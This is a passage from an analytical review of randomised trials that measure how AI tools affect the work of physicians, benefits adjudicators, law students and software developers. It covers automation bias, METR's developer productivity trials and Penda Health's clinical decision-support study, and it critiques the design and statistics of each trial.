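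Everett and colleagues also found that seeing the physician's answer influenced the model's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answer, despite a prompt to disregard that answer. A physician who has missed the right diagnosis may therefore get a list built around the wrong ones. Software can prevent this by generating the model's analysis before the model receives the physician's answer, and showing it to the physician only after they have answered.

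### When the suggestions are wrong

These trials measure the average effect of a model that is right in some cases and wrong in others. Adding deliberate errors to the model's suggestions can isolate the effect of a wrong one. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult prepared suggestions from GPT-4o as well as ordinary resources. Half the physicians received only sound suggestions, while the other 22 received a deliberate error in three of the six.

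One case was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) writes that the altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and that it cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A physician could have noticed this by comparing the suggestion with the case.

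| | Sound suggestions | Three of six false | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss was about 28 points on each case with an error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each case with an error.

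Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. Bihorac notes that the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

The control group had perfect advice, which no real system provides, and nobody worked without AI. A hospital therefore cannot use the trial to judge whether an imperfect model is worse than none. Suppose that physicians would score 80% on these cases without AI, 85% with a sound suggestion and 57% with a false one. A sound suggestion would then add 5 points and a false one would subtract 23, so the model would improve the average score if fewer than about 18% of its suggestions were false, whereas half were false in the trial.

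Studies that measured unaided performance suggest that bad advice can be worse than none. Bihorac cites a 2023 experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used hardly helped. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports the same pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals.

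Experience may offer some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised vignette study of breast imaging, radiology residents with more training were much less susceptible to it (odds ratio 0.09), although only 20 residents took part. Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of this kind in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that they do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

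### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who receives a confident but false opinion from a specialist may make the same mistake. Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists possible causes such as overconfidence in technology and letting the machine do the thinking. The trial compared true and false suggestions that all came from ChatGPT, so it could not separate these causes from the general effect of being told something false.

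A third group could show whether false suggestions lower physicians' scores because of their content or because they come from ChatGPT. This group would get the same false suggestions, word for word, but attributed to a consultant physician. If their scores fell just as much, the misinformation itself would explain the drop. If false suggestions lowered scores by 28 points per case when attributed to ChatGPT and by 20 when attributed to a consultant, only eight points would be due to the machine. Judging by the precision of the original trial, detecting that difference would take about 90 physicians per group, four times as many as Qazi and colleagues had. A fourth group, given sound suggestions attributed to the consultant, would show whether physicians' trust in correct advice also depends on its source.

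A hospital would respond differently to the two explanations. If physicians trust machines too much, changing how the software presents its suggestions might help. If any plausible falsehood misleads them, the hospital mainly needs a more accurate model or better ways to check the model's output.

A 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians tests whether a behavioural nudge affects how often they uncritically accept incorrect recommendations from a language model. According to its registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, both groups receive recommendations on six vignettes from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model than those in the other trials here. One group also receives the nudge, which consists of a statement of the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded signal of confidence in each recommendation.

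The nudge combines a general accuracy figure with a coloured signal, so the comparison cannot show which of them works. The accuracy figure is easy to provide. The coloured signal helps only if it gives a warning when the model is wrong, and Barone and colleagues cite an evaluation in which four families of models tended to report too much confidence. The quality estimator in the translation experiment also failed to flag most of the risky translations clearly. A trial of such signals should therefore use the confidence scores that the real software would produce, including misleading ones.

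### Simulated consultations

In a vignette, somebody has already questioned the patient, examined them and left out most of what doesn't matter. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, made physicians do more of this work themselves. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patient answered questions and gave examination results on request but volunteered no diagnosis. A separate assistant, also built on GPT-4o, listened to the conversation. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the physician saw the assistant's suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations.

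Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. These included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took 11% longer on average with the assistant.

The comparison favoured the assistant. Physicians working without it could not use reference works or web searches, unlike the control groups in the GPT-4 trials. A physician can also improve a list of three diagnoses by copying one of the assistant's suggestions into third place. For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 20.1. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

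The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases, by 44 points in the hardest quarter, and to do slight harm in the easiest. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They used how often physicians without the assistant got the case wrong, and each case had only about three such consultations. A case on which three physicians happened to do badly counted as hard, so almost any comparison group would have looked better on it.

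The study's analysis of wrong suggestions is more useful. The assistant also ran in the background when physicians could not see it, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistake without its influence. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 57% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 40% if it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 points (−2.7 to 36.8), so it could be due to chance.

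Physicians agreed with wrong suggestions 57% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 40% of the time on their own, so counting agreement alone would overstate automation bias. The published counts allow a fuller comparison, assuming that a correct first diagnosis always counted as agreeing with a correct suggestion.

| Assistant's suggestion | Physician's first diagnosis | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
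|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Correct | Wrong | 26 of 73 (36%) | 16 of 89 (18%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Wrong | The same mistake | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Wrong | A different mistake | 14 of 47 (30%) | 16 of 51 (31%) |

Showing a correct suggestion raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 18 points, and showing a wrong one lowered it by about the same amount. On these figures, the assistant helps if it is right more than about half the time, and it was right in 62% of consultations. The counts are small. Physicians who could see the suggestions may also have asked different questions, so the wrong suggestions may differ between the two groups. But the method doesn't require seeded errors, and researchers could add it to almost any trial by recording what the model would have suggested to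 the control group.

Simulated consultations are closer to practice than vignettes, but real patients are harder to interview than simulated ones. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did better with a chatbot than real people, who often left out important details. In the Madrid study, physicians could ask good questions when a patient was vague, but the simulated patients may rarely have been vague. The simulated patients also had no long record full of old diagnoses, and nobody interrupted the physician.

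### The argument for testing the model alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors cite GPT-4's 92% in the first trial as part of their argument against requiring physicians to supervise AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, was published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They predict that AI will be ready to work autonomously in some medical workflows by 2030.

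*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) argues that adding a physician to a superior model would introduce more errors than it removes. According to the article, models already do better than physicians at several tasks, including taking a history and choosing a diagnosis. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than AI alone when the AI was better. Experts also tend to override good advice from algorithms, and may lose their own skills as they use AI more.

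The trials in this section support the first part of the argument better than the last.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |

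Only the first trial shows a large gap between the model and the physicians who used it. In that trial, the researchers used their own prompt to get the answers that scored 92%, and they didn't show those answers to the physicians, who wrote their own prompts. Most of the gap disappeared when Everett and colleagues showed physicians the model's complete analysis. Their abstract gives the model's score as 90%, but that appears to be a median, while the physicians' scores are means. The model's mean score was 87%.

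The 92% result may therefore mean that a chat window is a poor way to deliver a model's knowledge to a physician. However, none of these trials found that physicians using the model did better than the model alone. The comparisons are imprecise, and for treatment decisions the interval runs from 9 points worse with a physician to 7 points better. If a physician's review takes ten minutes and adds nothing, a hospital has good reason to find out whether the model can do that task alone.

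Goh and colleagues warn against using their diagnosis trial to justify autonomous diagnosis, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the cases. The Madrid study suggests that this preparation matters. The assistant in that study had to rely on what came up in conversation and did not do significantly better than unaided physicians, although the study was too small to rule out a sizeable advantage.

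Other systems can interview patients themselves. Google's AMIE, a model for medical conversations, questioned simulated patients in 159 consultations, and physician assessors rated its history-taking well above that of primary care physicians. Barone and colleagues describe a 2026 study of 100 simulated multi-visit cases, in which AMIE's treatment plans were non-inferior to those of 21 primary care physicians. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter, a critic of the essay, accepts that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases. Curated inputs are therefore a reason to distrust the 92%, but probably not a permanent barrier.

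The scoring is another weak point, because a rubric that rewards complete lists favours a model that writes them, and neither GPT-4 trial deducted points for dangerous advice. The physicians were also at a disadvantage in some of the comparisons the essay cites. In one, they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the essay dismisses an unfavourable meta-analysis for relying on old versions of ChatGPT, although its own evidence also comes from outdated models. This is a fair criticism, but newer models are more capable, so relying on older ones is more likely to make the essay understate what AI can do. Two of the four authors have financial interests in AI medicine.

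According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome remain human duties however accurate AI becomes. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, likewise told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Better test scores cannot refute this position, but it does not settle how to divide the work. A physician could discuss the options with the patient and take responsibility for the plan without redoing the diagnosis. If studies show that physicians' corrections usually make a model's diagnoses worse, making physicians responsible for every diagnosis would do more to protect the hospital from legal liability than to protect its patients.

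Rare failures are the best reason to keep a physician involved for now. The three vignette trials scored the model alone on 18, 25 and 30 answers, with each set covering five or six cases. Even if all 30 answers had been safe and had come from different cases, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 10%. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses, though they often described these errors as mild and usually caught them. Cardiologists using AMIE made fewer errors overall, but the trial did not directly test AMIE alone, so it cannot show whether their supervision improved or worsened its results. Physicians also make rare and dangerous mistakes, so a fair test has to count such mistakes in every group.

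Such a test would be cheaper than it sounds, because the model doesn't need an hour to answer six cases. Researchers could give it 1,000 unedited records or simulated consultations, and have physicians with and without the model handle a random sample of the same cases. Specialists would grade dangerous errors separately from completeness, without knowing who made each decision. If they found no dangerous errors in the model's 1,000 answers, the true rate on similar cases would probably be below 0.3%. Most of the cost would be the specialists' time, because they would have to read all 1,000 answers.

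## Trials in law, public benefits and software

In the physician trials, graders could mark each answer against a rubric, but there is no answer key for what officials write when they decide claims for unemployment benefit. In the United States, a claimant explains why a job ended and the former employer gives its own account. If the accounts conflict or leave out something legally important, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both parties, then decides whether the claimant qualifies. Poor questions can add weeks to a claim or lead to a wrong refusal. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe building an AI tool to draft these questions and testing it with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department.

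### The Colorado trial

The researchers first watched adjudicators at work. Many kept their own questions in spreadsheets, then copied and adapted them for each claim. The tool replaces this step with two language models. The first suggests topics from the claim to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics or types other instructions, and the second model drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit.

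Claimants' data could not leave the state's own computing environment, so the team used a small open model, Llama 3 8B. To train the question-drafting model, the team took questions by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, tidied the wording with a larger model, and based 46,000 training examples on the results.

Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management judged the quality of the questions. For each claim, a reviewer compared two sets of questions without knowing who or what had written them, and rated which would be better to send to a real person on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Reviewers could apply their professional standards without the researchers having to define a good question. However, a reviewer can prefer the better of two bad drafts. The preference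 is also a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters, here a correct and prompt decision on the claim.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims in which the employee had quit, ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The starting condition was chosen at random. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without. The team chose this within-subjects design because adjudicators differ so much that comparing separate groups would have taken more people than the department could spare. One adjudicator was promoted and left early, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

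Reviewers also saw drafts that the model had written alone and the questions that the department had sent when it first handled each claim. The study randomised only whether adjudicators worked with or without the tool. The old questions concerned the same claims, but other adjudicators had written them under different conditions.

| Drafts compared | Number of comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
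|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool, adjudicator without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Adjudicator with the tool, model alone | 202 | Strongly for the adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |
| Model alone, old questions | 90 | Model 54%, old questions 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator without the tool, old questions | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, old questions 26% (p = 0.001) |

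The tool did not save time either. Drafting took four seconds less on average with it (p = 0.8). That p-value implies a margin of error of very roughly half a minute, so a saving of more than about a minute per claim is unlikely. Adjudicators said the tool let them finish easy claims quickly, but they spent the time gained editing the drafts for harder ones. They followed up on 87% of claims in both conditions, asking an average of 4.3 questions on those claims with the tool and 3.8 without it.

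All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent, but only half thought it saved them time.

### Why the historical comparison misled

Reviewers preferred the model's questions to the old ones by 54% to 31%, but they preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool by an even wider margin, 56% to 26%, so most of the apparent improvement was not due to AI. Without a control group, the department would probably have concluded that the tool worked, since its users were also happy with it.

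The paper's discussion describes the model as having "significantly outperformed" the old questions, but the evidence is weaker than that, with a p-value of 0.1 from 90 comparisons. The paper also concludes that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator working under ideal conditions, but reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators to the model.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the unaided adjudicators did so much better than the old records. Managers helped choose the participants, who may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. The participants also had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put all the relevant information in one place. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Randomisation leaves this effect in both conditions, so the comparison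 between them is fair but may describe people working more carefully than usual.

Further studies could separate these explanations. Reviewers could compare the eight participants' old questions with their colleagues' old questions on similar claims to see whether the participants were already better. The department could then impose a normal caseload in randomly chosen weeks to measure the effect of time pressure. The Hawthorne effect is harder to isolate, but it should weaken if a trial runs for months within the ordinary claims system.

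The tool may have added nothing for the people who used it because careful adjudicators with plenty of time had little to gain from a small model's draft. Or the tool may also have improved the work done without it, a possibility the paper does not discuss. An adjudicator who saw a good question one week could save it and reuse it the next. The first week is free of this problem, but it produced only about 80 drafts, too few to settle the matter.

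Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to improve quality in practice, especially when claims surge and the department hires inexperienced staff. This is plausible. Suppose careful adjudicators' questions score 75 out of 100 with or without the tool, hurried adjudicators' own questions score 60, and the model's drafts score 68. Hurried adjudicators would then do better by sending the drafts unchanged. But they might also accept a draft that misses the central issue in the claim. The trial did not test anyone under pressure, so the department would need another randomised comparison during a busy period.

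There is some evidence that the tool helped weaker adjudicators. Two of them said it often pointed out topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they had it, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it (p < 0.001). Their unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. If this result held up, claimants' chances would depend less on who handled their case.

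However, the group had only two people, and the researchers defined it by its members' answers after using the tool. The paper suggests that the model may help less experienced adjudicators, but it did not group people by experience. The low p-value is also less convincing than it seems, because the analysis accounts for similarity between comparisons of the same pair of adjudicators but not between different pairs that share an adjudicator. If these two people happened to write poor drafts in their weeks without the tool, their weeks with it would look better even if it had not helped them.

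The trial is also only partly reassuring about automation bias. Adjudicators left the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals, so adjudicators were clearly reading the drafts. But the researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial did not measure how often an adjudicator would send a misleading question to a claimant.

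### Legal drafting with GPT-4

Researchers in law had started randomised trials a few years earlier, with students. In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). For each task, they randomly assigned students to work with or without GPT-4. All the students had several hours of training in using the model, and the graders did not know which answers had been written with its help.

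| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint that opens a lawsuit | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 made the students faster at every task but barely changed the quality of their work. The largest gain in quality, for the contract, was less than the usual step from a B to a B+. Where the model improved quality, it helped the weakest students most. Slow and fast students saved about the same amount of time.

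Choi and colleagues call these results almost certainly a lower bound on how much AI can improve the efficiency of legal services, because lawyers would have specialised tools, more practice and newer models. This argument is convincing about the technology but less so about the people, since a lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts may already work faster than a student and so have less time to save.

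### Newer tools and invented facts

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Vincent AI, made by the legal technology company vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, 127 students took part. They completed six tasks with one of the two tools or without AI.

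This time AI improved quality as well as speed. LawNext (2025), a news site on legal technology, reports better work in four of the six assignments. Productivity rose significantly in five, by 50% to 130%, and the tools did especially well on complex tasks such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave ranges of 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. The gains are large in both versions, though the exact percentages evidently depend on choices in the analysis.

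The second trial established that students did better with either tool than without AI. It did not establish that the newer models caused the improvement in quality since 2023. That is a historical comparison, like the one in Colorado, because the two trials had different students and different tasks. A third group using GPT-4 would have shown how much of the improvement came from the newer technology.

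The two tools differed in how often students' work contained hallucinations (invented facts or cases). vLex's *Ready for Primetime* quotes the study as finding 11 in the work done with o1-preview. That is about one for every 23 assignments, if the students completed all their assignments and these were split equally among the three conditions. According to the earlier version of the paper, students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI. vLex advertises that Vincent AI hallucinates less than human researchers, but there were so few cases in total that a small difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

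For a law firm, 11 invented facts may matter more than the average grade, because a single invented case in a court filing can harm a client and a lawyer's career. The firm has to check every citation, so its net saving is the time the student saves minus the time a supervisor spends checking. Law firms and the two universities paid for the trial, and OpenAI and vLex gave participants free access to their tools.

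Another worry is that lawyers who rely on AI will stop learning to reason for themselves. In April 2026, Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota published a trial testing this with about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy's website, one group used AI from the outset and the other used it only to edit a finished draft. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that the students who used AI early did better on later work, even when they no longer had it. This is evidence against an immediate loss of skill on one set of tasks, but it cannot rule out a loss after years of daily use, which worries many firms.

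### What law students can stand in for

All three legal trials used students. This is a reasonable choice for the tasks in the first trial, since a student in the last years of law school may be drafting the same documents at a firm a few months later. The results are therefore a fair guide to how AI affects new lawyers' work on self-contained tasks when they have all the facts.

These trials are a poor guide to how AI would affect the work of the partner who signs the document. A partner may know that this client will never accept arbitration, or that a certain judge dislikes long complaints, and neither fact appears in the instructions. Such knowledge could make AI less useful, because the partner has to explain it to the model or correct the draft afterwards, but also safer, because the partner may recognise an invented case.

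In Choi and colleagues' trial, AI improved the quality of work less for more able students, but it saved fast students about as much time as slow ones. If that pattern continued beyond law school, experienced lawyers would work faster with AI but not better. But the Colorado adjudicators gained neither speed nor quality, so extending the pattern from students to experts is risky.

### Experienced developers who slowed down

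Software developers are easier to study at work than lawyers because their projects are often public and they can divide their work into many separate tasks. In early experiments, all participants did the same task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI features significantly shortened the time 96 Google engineers took to complete a complex assignment. In another experiment, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI.

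Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, objected that such tasks require little knowledge of an existing project. In their trial, run by METR, 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. When it was, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

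Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine learning specialists were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

The researchers also used the forecasts to estimate the effect. Average times alone show a slowdown of 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggest that the tasks that allowed AI were, by chance, slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. The assignment could not have influenced the forecasts, because the developers made them before the coin toss.

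To find out why AI slowed people down, the team examined 21 possible causes using interviews, usage data and 143 hours of screen recordings. It found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They already knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
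- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

Becker and colleagues stress that this list is speculative, because the trial was too small to test so many causes. They found less support for some obvious objections. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and only three of 54 recordings showed someone using AI when it was forbidden. Waiting for the AI took up 4% of the time.

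The trial provides little evidence about beginners or new projects, and the researchers expected better models to change the result. Even so, it is important that people who used a tool for dozens of hours could not tell whether it was slowing them down.

### How the result has changed

METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, suggested that AI sped developers up, unlike the first. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Because developers held back tasks that suit AI, these figures probably underestimate the time saved, and METR treats them as very weak evidence of how much had changed since early 2025.

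METR dropped the condition without AI from its latest pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants had eight hours of working time to make the same language model training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

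Unlike in the previous experiment, participants cannot hold back tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. But because this design compares two models, it does not show how long the job would take a person alone, so it cannot answer the original question. Researchers could chain such comparisons over successive models, but only if every comparison uses the same task or if speed-ups carry over between tasks. METR's pilot used one task, and a better model may help with it more or less than usual.

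The 19% slowdown is therefore a result about early 2025, not an estimate of the effect of current tools. Current tools very probably speed developers up, but METR's trials do not yet show by how much. Faster coding may also raise a company's output by less than expected. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but with AI agents, colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and sent it back for revision more often. A trial that times only the coding would miss this extra review and revision. The firms did not adopt AI at random, so other changes may have contributed to these results.

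### What self-reports are worth

Most organisations judge their AI tools by asking the people who use them. The trials allow a comparison between such answers and measured effects.

| Trial | What users believed | What the trial measured |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | The tool was useful (all eight); it saved time (half) | Four seconds saved per draft, no clear gain in quality |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4 helped more with speed than with quality | 12% to 32% less time, little change in grades |
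| Becker and colleagues | AI saved 20% of their time | AI added 19% |

The law students judged GPT-4's effects accurately. Before they knew their grades, they even identified the tasks on which it improved quality most. One reason may be that each student had recently done similar tasks with and without the model. But the developers had this experience too, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The effects were also larger and more consistent for the students, and in the direction that most people expect from AI, so the students could have been right about time savings simply because they expected AI to save time.

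The developers estimated time reasonably well, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. Becker and colleagues' main outcome was also self-reported, since developers recorded how long they had worked on each task. The developers misjudged how AI had affected their speed, which required them to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. Some also found working with AI less tiring and may have mistaken this for working faster.

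Narrow questions about events seem to produce more informative answers than broad ones about value. In Colorado, all eight adjudicators rated the tool as useful, so that question did not distinguish between them. Their answers about missed topics did distinguish the two who asked more questions with the tool and apparently wrote better ones. That is only two people, but the question is easy to add to a survey.

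Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI also speeds up work that matters little. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. A survey that asks only about speed would therefore overstate the gain.

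Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who claimed, on two or more questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect the public output of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The respondents were also unusual, as only about 2% of those contacted by email answered.

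Correcting a survey with the error found in an old trial does not work well. Respondents who report working three times as fast are claiming to save 67% of their time. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their savings by 39 percentage points, and subtracting this would leave 28%. But the respondents had different jobs and better models than those developers, and some of them may have been right. An organisation needs to measure the error among its own staff by randomly assigning some of their tasks to be done without AI and comparing the measured saving with the saving they report.

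The median respondent to METR's survey also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR suggests giving such answers real consequences by taking away some people's access for a month with a known probability. If an employer did this, chance would decide who lost the tools among people who had agreed to the same terms, and their output could be compared with that of colleagues who kept access.

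## Evidence from systems in live use

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice randomly chosen which of its clinicians could use an AI tool with real patients. Most are clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. The tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o and displays its advice on tests, diagnosis and treatment. Researchers have studied whether clinicians with the tool make fewer errors, whether they follow both its good and its bad advice, and whether their patients do better.

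### Errors in the records

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a first version of the tool that required clinicians to press a button and choose one of four kinds of feedback. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background. The new version checks each section of the patient's record when the clinician finishes it, then shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell with advice the clinician may open, or a red warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

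In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without this version of the tool over 11 weeks. In their abstract they call this a quality improvement study and do not mention randomisation. It deserves more weight than that label suggests, because Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the tool. Some clinicians left before the study started, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not.

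A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits on five-point scales. Either of the two lowest ratings counted as an error. The table covers the last seven weeks.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
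| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, suggests that such high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

The panel judged clinicians' notes, which don't always match what the clinicians did. If a clinician told a mother when to bring her child back but did not write it down, the visit could count as having an error. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Ratings by two LLMs showed reductions in treatment errors of 22% and 19%, both larger than the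 reduction in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians who get feedback from an LLM learn to write notes that LLMs rate highly.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random rating mistakes affect both groups and shrink the measured difference between them. For example, if raters notice 70% of real errors and wrongly report an error in 30% of sound visits, a true difference of ten percentage points appears as 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4 points. Careless rating could therefore hide a real benefit, but a false one would require a systematic difference between the groups, such as longer notes.

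Some of the 12.7% reduction in treatment errors may also have come from coaching alone. In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little else, and treatment errors fell by just 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%). The larger reduction came after Penda had colleagues coach the clinicians who had the tool, and showed each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. Penda could have separated the effects of the coaching and the tool by coaching the control group too. The tool ran for that group with its output hidden, so Penda could have coached those clinicians on their hidden warnings without letting them see the tool during visits.

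The tool improved records but lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without it to 16.4 minutes with it. In a follow-up call eight days later, which only about 38% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyse it and write it up.

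### Which advice clinicians followed

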